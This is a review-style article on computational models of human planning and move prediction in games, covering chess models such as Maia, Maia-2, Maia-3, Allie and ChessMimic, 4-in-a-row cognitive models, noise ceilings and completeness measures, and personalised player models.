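A single search depth isn't enough to describe a person, because people adjust how far they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles on a phone. Players had to collect all the gems on a grid by drawing a path that didn't visit any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead.

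The researchers compared 65 players with eight versions of a planning program, each looking a different number of gems ahead. People's first attempts best matched the version that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle. In puzzles that required planning five gems ahead, for example, people behaved most like the five-gem planner. A model that gave each person a fixed planning depth would plan too far in easy puzzles and not far enough in hard ones. The comparison was fairly coarse, however, because it used only the number of gems people collected before they first turned back.

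### Inferring how long a person searches

Jacob and colleagues deal with this variation by treating the amount of search as a hidden quantity, which they call an inference budget. The model assumes that a person has a certain probability of using each budget, and that the budget determines how long they search before choosing. The probability of a move is then a weighted average over all budgets b:

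P(move) = Σ P(b) × P(move given b)

For example, suppose that the best of the three chess moves seems to win only 40% of the time after a brief search, and that only a longer search reveals the true figure of 60%. The player searches briefly on 70% of turns and longer on the other 30%. With a sensitivity of 10, the probabilities are:

| | Best move | Second-best move | Worst move |
|---|---|---|---|
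| After a brief search | 17% | 77% | 6% |
| After a longer search | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Overall | 30% | 65% | 5% |

The player now chooses the second-best move more than twice as often as the best one, which softmax can't reproduce when it uses the true values. If the player does find the best move, the probability that they searched longer on that turn rises from 30% to 60%. Over many moves, a modeller can use this evidence to estimate how long the player usually searches.

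Jacob and colleagues use search methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer. One long search therefore also gives the predictions for all the shorter ones, which makes it practical to try every possible budget.

In the first test, five simulated travellers with search limits of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps moved through mazes. The model recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the travellers' actions, compared with 20% for softmax. But the test favoured the model because the simulated travellers followed its rules.

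The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 42.06% for a neural network trained on human moves, with no search. A rival model, which inferred how much players of each rating relied on search rather than on first impressions, predicted 43.77%. In a game where players described colours to each other, inferring the amount of reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy over a softmax version.

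The estimated budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for players facing stronger opponents and in games with more time. So they reflected real differences in how much people think, even though they added little to the model's accuracy.

### Overlooked features

People can also miss things that are only one move away. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* reports that in games where the goal is to get several pieces in a row, players concentrate on winning sequences that their own last move made possible. This shortcut saves a lot of searching and generally works well in the endgames studied, but it makes players blind to the opponent's winning moves.

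van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built oversights into a model of a game called 4-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. The model chooses a move in the following steps:

1. It randomly ignores some of the patterns on the board, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. This represents lapses of attention.
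2. It estimates the value of a position by counting the remaining patterns, giving each type a weight and adding some random noise.
3. It searches ahead, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and discards moves that look much worse than the others.
4. It stops after a while and chooses the move with the highest estimated value.

The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 people who had played against each other. It correctly predicted an average of 40.8% of their moves in games not used for fitting. They compared it with 22 alternatives, including versions with parts removed, and found that good predictions required the pattern counts, the search and the lapses of attention. A model that always made an objectively correct move predicted people's moves less accurately.

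In another experiment, 30 observers watched short sequences of play and judged whether they came from people or from the model. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore pass for a human player over about nine moves while failing to predict most of a particular person's moves.

The model also helped explain how people improve. Thirty players gained about 90 Elo points over five practice sessions. The researchers attributed 46 of these points to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning. In a separate experiment, players with more time per move planned further ahead but didn't play any better. The fitted model suggests this was because they also overlooked more patterns.

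Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, that no theory yet describes, step by step, how people plan in chess. The best predictors of human chess moves are neural networks trained on records of games, which can learn people's errors without an explicit account of what causes them.

### Estimating the noise ceiling in 4-in-a-row

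When a model like this one fails to predict a move, it may have missed a pattern in human play, or the player may have done something unpredictable. If the same position came up thousands of times, a researcher could measure that unpredictability by counting the moves people made and calculating the entropy. But 4-in-a-row has about 12 million billion possible positions, and most of those that arise after the opening appear only once, even in a very large collection of games.

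*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) uses neural networks to get around this problem. A network can combine evidence from similar positions and, with enough data, learn patterns that no researcher has thought of. The data were 10,874,547 games from a mobile app, played by about 1.2 million people who always moved first against a computer opponent. The researchers used 90% of the games for training, 5% to monitor training and 5% for the final test.

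They trained 25 networks, with 5 to 80 hidden layers and 200 to 4,000 units per layer, and kept enlarging them until the log loss on the test games stopped falling. The largest network predicted 41.71% of moves and had a log loss of 1.87 nats, the same uncertainty as a random draw from six or seven equally likely squares. The model with pattern counts and lapses of attention, now fitted to the whole population together, predicted 34.88% of moves and had a log loss of 2.17 nats.

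The gap of 0.30 nats shows that human play contains regularities the cognitive model doesn't capture. Randomness alone can't explain the gap, because the network predicted the same moves better from the same information. To find these regularities, the researchers first looked at the moves the model predicted worst. These were often slips, such as failing to take an immediate win, and the network hadn't predicted them either. The researchers then calculated the KL divergence between the network's and the model's probabilities in each position, and inspected the positions where it was largest.

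This comparison led to three additions to the model, each on top of the previous one:

- **Opening bias.** People often start in a corner, especially the upper left, although there is no strategic reason to do so. Adding this preference improved the predictions slightly.
- **Defence.** The model often ignored an opponent's immediate threat because it had found an attractive attacking move elsewhere and discarded the defensive one. People rarely did this. Giving extra weight to threats was the most useful change.
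- **Dead lines.** People seemed to build or block lines that no longer had room for four pieces. Adding such lines corrected some predictions but made others worse, so there was no overall gain.

The best version, which had the first two additions, reduced the original model's log loss by 0.03 nats, only about a tenth of the gap. The network must have learned many other regularities that the researchers can't yet describe.

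The network's log loss of 1.87 is an upper limit on the randomness in human play. It equals the entropy of human play plus the network's own KL divergence, and nobody knows how large the second term is. Larger networks brought no further improvement, which suggests that the divergence is small, but a different design or more data might still do better.

A more important limitation is that the network's only input was the current position of the pieces. It had no information about who was playing, how strong they were, how they had played before or how long they had been thinking. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes the result as a noise ceiling, meaning the best prediction possible given irreducible randomness. But the randomness is irreducible only for a predictor whose sole input is the board. If one person always opens in the corner and another in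 the centre, the network has to divide its probability between the two squares, while a predictor with data on each player's past games could predict both moves correctly.

Other inputs might help, but how much has to be tested. The network predicted strong players better than weak ones, so a player's rating would at least indicate how confident to be in a prediction. The earlier version of the cognitive model predicted 40.8% of moves when the researchers fitted it to each person, compared with 34.88% when they fitted one version to everybody. This may suggest that individual habits matter, but the two figures come from different players and different opponents. Some inputs may add little on average. In chess, access to the clock changed a model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Models of individual chess players are a more direct test of how much it helps to know who is playing.

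### Measuring how complete a model is

Noise ceilings make it possible to compare models across very different tasks. Predicting 55% of daily rises and falls in a share price would be a great success, while predicting 55% of the Earth's movements would be a terrible failure. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, who use this comparison, propose to measure how much of the achievable improvement a model achieves:

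completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

A model that is no better than the naive guess scores 0%, and one that reaches the noise ceiling scores 100%. The measure works with any kind of error, including log loss. For the chess player who never considers the best move, the naive guess gives each of the three moves an equal chance and has a log loss of 1.10, while the lowest achievable log loss is 0.27. Softmax with the best sensitivity has a log loss of 1.02, so its completeness is only about 9%, even though the player is highly predictable.

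To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a table. It has a row for each combination of inputs, and the prediction in each row is the average or most common response in the training data. This requires many responses to exactly the same question, so it works for simple experiments but not for most positions in a board game. They applied it to three problems:

| Problem | Model | Naive error | Model's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
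|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a price on a lottery (average squared error) | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Choosing an action in an unfamiliar game (share of wrong predictions) | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Making up coin flips (average squared error) | Alternation after streaks | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the first problem, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses differently and give distorted weights to probabilities, still had a large error. But the table showed that a model using only the prizes and their probabilities could remove almost none of this error.

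The second problem involved games in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that people respond to opponents who think less far ahead than they do. It was 68% complete in the games measured here, but 97% complete in games where one action was clearly best against an opponent choosing at random. So a model's completeness score can change considerably with the set of questions used to measure it.

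In the third problem, people tried to produce random sequences of eight coin flips, and the models had to predict the last flip from the first seven. People tend to switch after a streak, but this tendency accounted for only 14% of the achievable improvement. Counting the heads in the first seven flips and learning what people did next for each count accounted for 59%, so the sequences contained patterns that the existing theories had largely missed.

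*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several experiments on risky choices and repeated games in which other simple economic models were also nearly complete. It notes, however, that machine learning might find more structure with more data.

A high score can also be misleading if a model is so flexible that it could fit almost any behaviour. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model fits artificial data. A model that fits such data badly is more restrictive, which makes its success with real people more meaningful. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that counts all the predictions a theory allows, including bad ones, whereas the original measure counts only those that fit best after the researcher has seen the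 data.

Even with these refinements, completeness depends on the inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues used people's answers to five lotteries to sort them into three groups, then made separate predictions for each group. The lowest achievable error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, though the comparison is rough because the second figure came from a different selection of people and lotteries. The drop suggests that part of the apparent noise came from differences between people, which five answers were enough to reveal. Prospect theory was still about 96% complete within the groups, so the improvement came from knowing more about the people rather than from a better theory of risk. A finer grouping, or a separate model for each person, might lower the error further.

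## Predicting the moves of chess players at a given strength

Ratings make it simple to group chess players by strength, and people play enough games, over a billion online in 2019 alone, to train and test a separate model for each level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess partly for this reason and partly because machines are superhuman at it, so a program's failure to match people's moves can't be due to a lack of ability.

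The researchers took games from Lichess, a free online platform where the average rating was 1525. They made nine test sets, one for each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, each with 10,000 games between players in the same band. They left out the fastest games, the first five moves by each player (which many people know by heart) and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per test set. In each position, a program had to predict the move the person played.

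The researchers wanted a model that would often correctly predict the moves people play. They also wanted a version intended for players rated 1300 to predict those players' moves better than the moves of players rated 1100 or 1900.

### Weakened engines

The usual way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how many turns ahead it can look. If limited search were the main difference between people and engines, an engine with the right limit should make roughly the same moves as a person of equal strength.

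McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, then the world champion among chess programs, which looked between 1 and 15 turns ahead. They also tested eight versions of Leela, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. The weaker versions of Leela came from earlier in its training. The table shows where some of these programs, and some of the models trained on human games, were most accurate:

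| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 turn ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 turns ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 turns ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, second-strongest version listed | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
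| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Across all the test sets, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version, including the one that looked only one turn ahead, matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every rating, so the best version for predicting a weak player would be one that could easily beat that player.

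The strongest versions had only a small advantage, however. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar comparison on players rated up to 1600. Stockfish matched 36.2% of their moves when it looked 3 turns ahead and 36.9% when it looked 15 turns ahead, although it plays much better chess at the greater depth.

A likely reason is that a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person. An engine that looks five turns ahead sees every capture available on the next move, but a beginner may overlook one. The same engine will miss a trap that takes eight turns to work, which a person might recognise from an earlier game. Even weak players often find good moves, and a stronger engine finds more of those moves.

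Weaker versions of Leela, made by stopping its training early, were no better at predicting human moves. The strongest version matched at most 46% of the players' moves. A somewhat weaker one matched about 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it did not model any particular kind of human player.

### Training on human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg developed Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. That many games of self-play would be enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Maia instead learned to give as much probability as possible to the move the person made. It takes in the position and recent moves and, without looking ahead, predicts the move with the highest probability.

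Each version of Maia was most accurate for players at or near the rating it was trained on, usually those one band higher, and its accuracy fell for players further away in either direction. Accuracy was lowest when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, but at 46% it still equalled the best result of any other engine at any rating. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same whether a position had one clearly best move or several good ones.

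The versions of Maia trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, and the figure reached 79% for versions trained on players closer in rating. Much of what Maia learned therefore applied to players of very different strengths.

### Progress on a shared test

Later models are easier to compare because several research groups have used the same test. Zhang and colleagues built it from about 18,000 Lichess games played in 2022, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band. The games were blitz, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game. After removing each player's first five moves and any moves made with under 30 seconds left, they had 884,049 positions.

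| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million across nine networks |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie (2024), without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie (2024), with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% | 79 million |

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI had not designed for chess, the moves of a game so far in standard chess notation and had it continue the text. It predicted people's moves better than either Maia or Maia-2. It may have seen many games in its training text, so the result is weak evidence of how efficiently it learned.

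Two newer models appeared in 2026. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) trained 14 small networks for different rating bands. On a reconstruction containing 96% of the shared test, they matched 56.2% of players' moves, while Maia-3 matched 57.3% on the same positions.

In November, Dziwniel and Lu reported a model that beats Maia-3 by taking the clock into account. On 515,927 blitz positions from May 2026, selected by the same rules as the shared test, it matched 57.9% of moves, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. The lead grew to 1.3 percentage points when they included time trouble, opening moves and games at other speeds, and to 4.9 points among players with less than 5% of their time left. Replacing the clock information with information from random positions removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points.

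### Where the gains came from

Under the rules of chess, earlier moves are almost irrelevant to finding the best move, but they can help predict what a person will play next. For example, a player who has just moved two pieces toward the enemy king is probably planning an attack. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about three percentage points.

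Tang and colleagues left earlier moves out of Maia-2's input, partly to make training faster, and expected this to have little effect on predictions. Monroe and colleagues later measured the effect in a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3. Adding the last seven positions raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions gave no further improvement. History helped most with weaker players, possibly because it gave the model information about how the individual was playing.

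It is less certain how much move history contributes to Allie's lead over the original Maia. Allie receives every move since the start of the game. Zhang and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues both write that Maia receives only the current position, but the original study describes a version of Maia with access to recent moves.

The original Maia had a separate network for each rating band and did not use the opponent's rating. Maia-2 is a single network that receives both players' ratings, so it can learn from games at every level and between unequal opponents. Allie and Maia-3 also use a single network. Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000. For a player rated 1500, it combines 70% of the first list with 30% of the second. Ratings of 1500 and 1510 therefore have almost the same representation, so the network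 doesn't need many examples of each.

Maia-2's predictions changed more smoothly with player strength than those of the separate Maia networks. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with about 1% for the separate networks. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

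Separate networks for different rating bands can also be highly accurate, however. ChessMimic went back to this approach, with only about 9 million parameters per network. Its networks correctly predicted 56.2% of moves, compared with 52.6% for Maia-2, when tested on one position from each of 4.8 million games played in April 2026. Lichess now has so many games that even a narrow rating band provides plenty of training data.

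Tang and colleagues estimated that 73% of Maia-2's improvement over the original Maia came from the network's design and 27% from more data. They compared Maia-2, which averaged 53.25% accuracy across three groups of players, with the best single Maia network, which averaged 51.39%. A version of Maia-2 trained on the original Maia's data scored 52.74%.

But in practice, people would use different Maia networks for players of different strengths. Choosing the best of the three listed Maia networks for each group raises the average to 52.43%. This reduces Maia-2's lead from 1.86 points to 0.82, and more data explains about 62% of the remaining lead.

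The evidence is clearer for Chessformer, the network design behind Maia-3. Chessformer represents the board as 64 squares and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. For example, a bishop at one end of a diagonal may closely connect the squares at both ends, but a pawn in between can break the connection. Monroe and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ways of representing position, using networks of similar size trained on the same data. The method raised move-prediction accuracy from about 54.7% to 55.4%.

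The resulting 5-million-parameter network came within 0.3 points of Allie without search, though Allie is 70 times larger. Increasing the network to 79 million parameters added 1.7 points. Allie gained little from being larger, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the number of available human games limited its performance.

### Whether looking ahead helps

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search to Maia, its accuracy in predicting players' moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though people think ahead in chess. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search could improve the same Maia networks if it stayed close to their predictions.

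Both studies used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations in the following steps:

1. At each position along a line of play, the search picks the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1). Q(a) is the result the search currently expects from the move, P(a) is the probability the human-trained network gives it, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries.
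2. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win. The search uses this estimate to update Q for the moves that led there.
3. After a fixed number of tries, the search predicts the move it has tried most often.

The number c controls how much weight the search gives to the network's predictions of human moves. Lowering c shifts the search away from the moves people usually make and towards whichever move seems to win most often.

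For a fixed amount of search, the method approximately finds the probabilities π that maximise this quantity:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(P, π)

The first part is the expected result, and KL(P, π) is the KL divergence from the network's probabilities to the new ones. The weight λ increases with c. Suppose the network gives a natural capture a 70% chance and a quiet move a 30% chance, and the search expects them to score 50% and 60% respectively. The best compromise depends on the weight:

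| Weight λ on staying close to the network | Capture | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 93% |

With a weight of 1, the search changes the human probabilities only slightly. With 0.01, it nearly always picks the stronger move, even though most people would play the other one.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of c, using 50 tries per position. They measured accuracy on chess players in the rating band that each Maia network was trained on, and on professional Go players:

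| Players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The right amount of search improved accuracy at every level, but only by 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 points for the strongest. The best value of c was lower for strong players, as one would expect if they calculate further and notice smaller differences between moves. Giving the search too much freedom reduced accuracy at every level, most of all for the weakest players.

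This probably explains much of the conflict with the original Maia result, because a search that departs too far from human habits finds moves the players would have missed. The largest loss Jacob and colleagues recorded was 3.7 points, so it may not explain all of the conflict.

For Allie, too, search improved playing strength much more than it improved predictions. Zhang and colleagues let Allie search longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer, averaging 50 simulations per position. Overall accuracy at predicting moves rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared among players rated 2300 or higher. A search of the same length in every position predicted moves just as well.

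A model can predict strong players' moves without explicitly looking ahead. Maia-3 doesn't search, but it is more accurate than Allie with search. Its largest gains over earlier models without search, up to 5 percentage points, were for very strong play. A better network can apparently learn to predict the results of some human calculation without carrying it out.

### The same split in Go

Another example comes from Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. It became stronger than a network trained on human games, but it was worse at predicting human moves.

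Jacob and colleagues note that the most accurate earlier predictors of human moves in chess and Go had all learned by imitation alone. The Go predictors had learned from the games of top players but reached only a middling expert level on online servers. The researchers trained their own Go model on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on 6,500 from 2015 and 2016. It predicted 57.8% of moves without search.

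A Go player often has hundreds of legal moves, compared with a few dozen in chess, yet models predict Go players' moves about as accurately as the best chess models predict chess players' moves. The number of legal moves is a poor guide to how predictable people are, because no serious player would consider most of them.

### Disagreement between engines

Chess engines often choose different moves from one another, so their low scores at predicting people's moves don't by themselves show that people are hard to predict. In the original Maia study, Stockfish searching 15 turns ahead chose the same move as Stockfish searching 11 turns ahead in only 69% of positions. It matched the strongest version of Leela in 47% of positions, not much more than the 41% of moves it matched for players rated 1900.

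Someone with a copy of either version of Stockfish and the same settings could normally predict its move exactly by running it. The two versions disagree partly because many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and a slightly deeper search can change how they rank. A person who picks the engine's second choice may have played just as well.

Models trained on human games provide better evidence. Maia-3 learned from more than two years of blitz games and still missed over 40% of moves on the shared test. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Monroe and colleagues also trained a 4-million-parameter Chessformer to predict the moves that Leela chose after searching. It was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for their 5-million-parameter model of human play.

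The two tests used different positions, so the comparison is rough. Leela's choices also involve some randomness, and some positions have more than one best move. But accuracy in the high fifties is clearly not unique to predictions of human play. A small network that sees only the board can predict a superhuman program's moves only slightly more accurately than a person's.

### Which moves count

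A model's accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves on the shared test, but 55.5% in Dziwniel and Lu's full collection from May 2026, which included faster and slower games. In Johnson's data, its accuracy ranged from 51.4% for players rated below 1000 to 61.9% for those rated 2200 or higher. The same model would therefore score higher on a test with a larger share of strong players.

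Excluding moves made in time trouble doesn't necessarily exclude the ones that are hardest to predict. Dziwniel and Lu's smaller model correctly predicted 59.1% of moves by players with less than 5% of their time left, compared with 54.8% when more than half remained. Even a version with no clock information was more accurate in time trouble. This may be because time trouble tends to come late in the game, where Zhang and colleagues also found moves easier to predict. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the positions were selected in the same way.

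Tang and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as it would be about a choice between four equally likely moves. Perplexity fell from 4.67 for the best original Maia network to 4.07 for Maia-2, a drop of 0.14 in log loss.

### How much room is left

The noise ceiling for chess is unknown. As in 4-in-a-row, most positions after the opening are too rare for anyone to measure it directly.

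ChessMimic gives a rough idea of the highest accuracy possible in common positions. Johnson recorded how often people chose each move in positions that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data with the same last 12 turns. These made up about 3% of the test positions, and in them the most popular recorded move matched only 52.4% of what people played. ChessMimic matched 53.0% in the same positions.

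With so many examples, counting gives a good estimate of the best possible accuracy for a predictor given only the position, the recent moves and the rating band. ChessMimic may have done slightly better because it also receives the player's exact rating and remaining time. Making better use of the board seems unlikely to improve its predictions much in these positions. But these positions come mainly from openings and endgames. People often choose between equally good openings as a matter of taste, so the best possible accuracy could be quite different in the middle of the game.

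Monroe and colleagues suspect that models can't predict more than about 50% of weaker players' moves. They argue that these players' decisions are simple enough for a model to learn but too inconsistent to predict reliably. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires a deeper understanding of the game, so models can still get better at it.

Johnson's results fit this explanation. Increasing Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters improved its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for players rated below 1000 and by 2.7 points for those rated 2200 or higher. This evidence is indirect, because information about the individual player might improve predictions even where larger networks no longer help.

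### What playing well and predicting people share

Predicting a player's moves and playing well are different problems in chess, but they overlap. Chessformer produced Maia-3 and also improved Leela, where it replaced an older type of network of about the same size. In 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the new version was between 105 and 112 Elo points stronger. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won several computer tournaments in which Stockfish competed.

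Maia-3 and Leela's new network share a design but were trained separately, Maia-3 on human games and Leela's network on Leela's games against itself. The result suggests that both tasks depend on recognising how pieces and squares relate to each other, and that a better design makes this easier to learn. Because the networks are separate, the result doesn't show that a single network has mastered both tasks, or that an improvement in one automatically improves the other.

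The experiments with search support the same conclusion. In many of the settings that Jacob and colleagues tested, search made the 1900-rated Maia both stronger and better at predicting people. Some versions won more than 90% of the time against the original network and still predicted human moves more accurately. The overlap between good moves and human moves is probably largest for strong players, because they play more good moves. To predict a weaker player, a model also has to learn which good moves the player will miss and what they will play instead, and self-play provides no examples of that.

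## Predicting individual chess players and their mistakes

If a model's only information about a player is their rating, some of its prediction errors come from the player having habits that others with that rating don't share. A model of the individual could avoid these errors.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, measured how many of a player's moves a model trained on that player's games could predict. They had expected these personal models to do little better than models of whole rating bands. They chose 400 Lichess players rated between 1000 and 2000 who had each played at least 20,000 games. For each player, they took the version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 80% of that player's blitz games. They then tested it on other games by the same player, excluding each side's first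 five moves.

The personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their players' moves, on average, than the best Maia network for each player. The choice of starting Maia version made little difference, even for players rated far below 1900. Starting from a network with random settings was much worse.

### How much data a personal model needs

The researchers also fine-tuned models for some players with fewer games. The number of games a person had played overstates how many the model learned from, so the table gives both:

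| Games played, at least | Median games used for training | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 games made predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the network overfit, learning accidental patterns in those games that didn't recur in others.

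For players with 20,000 games, Maia failed to predict 47.6% of moves and the personal models failed to predict 43.6%, so fine-tuning removed about one error in twelve. For the most active players, it removed about one in nine. The gain was still growing at the largest amounts of data, so individual differences may explain more of the uncertainty than these figures suggest, although the groups being compared contain different players.

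The personal models kept their lead throughout the game, even though by each side's fifteenth move almost none of the test positions had appeared in the training games. Players' favourite openings therefore don't explain the gain.

### Why recognising a player is easier

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the models to identify players. They ran all 400 models on the moves from 100 games by one of the 400 players, then named the person whose model predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the player correctly 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing, even though the models were wrong about more than 40% of individual moves.

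Identification can be this accurate because it adds up thousands of predictions. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and a wrong one predicts 50%, and that every prediction is independent of the others:

| Moves | Average lead of the right model | Typical random variation in the lead | Chance of beating one particular rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (about one game) | 2 | 4.5 | 67% |
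| 400 (ten games) | 20 | 14 | 92% |
| 4,000 (100 games) | 200 | 45 | over 99.999% |

The lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The player's next move is no easier to predict afterwards. Similarly, 4,000 tosses are enough to distinguish a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair one, but predicting the next toss is still nearly a guess.

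With n candidates, the right model makes the most correct predictions with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of moves is greater than

(24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the right model's relative advantage, which is 0.1 in the example because 55% is a tenth more than 50%. For 400 candidates and a 90% chance of success, the formula requires about 19,900 moves. About 4,000 were enough in practice, so the guarantee is cautious. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 1,700 moves, but halving the advantage quadruples the number required.

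Openings provide much of the evidence for identifying a player. With ten games, identification was 86% accurate using all moves, 47% without the first five moves by each side, and 11% without the first fifteen. With 100 games, accuracy was 98%, 95% and 55%. A player's later moves are therefore distinctive too, but identifying the player from them takes more games.

Mistakes are also distinctive. A simple classifier that used only how much each move worsened the player's position, according to a chess engine, identified just 1.4% of players. But the personal models identified 98.9% of players from their serious mistakes alone, which were about 35% of all moves by the researchers' count, compared with 98.3% from all moves. That difference is only two or three players out of 400, so it is weak evidence that mistakes are more distinctive than good moves. The results do suggest that players of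 similar strength make different mistakes.

### Learning from twenty games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* presents a system called Maia4All that works with far fewer by starting from similar players. It builds on Maia-2, which represents each of 11 rating bands by a list of 128 numbers. The method has four steps:

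1. The researchers pick the 100 players with the most games in each rating band, 1,100 in all, as prototypes. They give each prototype a separate list of numbers, then train the lists and the rest of the network together on the prototypes' games.
2. They train a second network to identify prototypes. It receives a collection of one prototype's moves, as positions before and after each move, and has to name the player.
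3. They give this matching network the moves of a new player. It assigns a probability to each prototype, and the researchers average the lists of the most similar ones, giving more weight to closer matches.
4. Starting from that average, they adjust only the new player's 128 numbers to fit the available games. The rest of the network stays fixed, which limits overfitting.

Matching comes first because it is easier. The network chooses from a fixed list of people, and it can use about 20 games to identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy.

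The researchers tested the method on 110 new players, ten from each rating band:

| Method | Accuracy with about 20 games | Accuracy with about 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the rating | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2, fine-tuned directly | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from the rating band | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from similar players | 53.2% | 53.7% |

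With 20 games, the full method is 1.8 points more accurate than Maia-2 and 1.9 points more accurate than the original Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* describes this as 250 times more efficient than the earlier approach, which needed 5,000 games. But the players in that earlier group had a median of 2,432 training games, so the reduction in games is closer to 120-fold.

Additional games helped surprisingly little. Accuracy reached 53.8% with about 2,500 games per player, only 0.6 points more than with 20. One reason may be that 128 numbers can't capture everything about a person. When the researchers adjusted the whole network instead, the results were slightly worse with 20 games but slightly better with 500.

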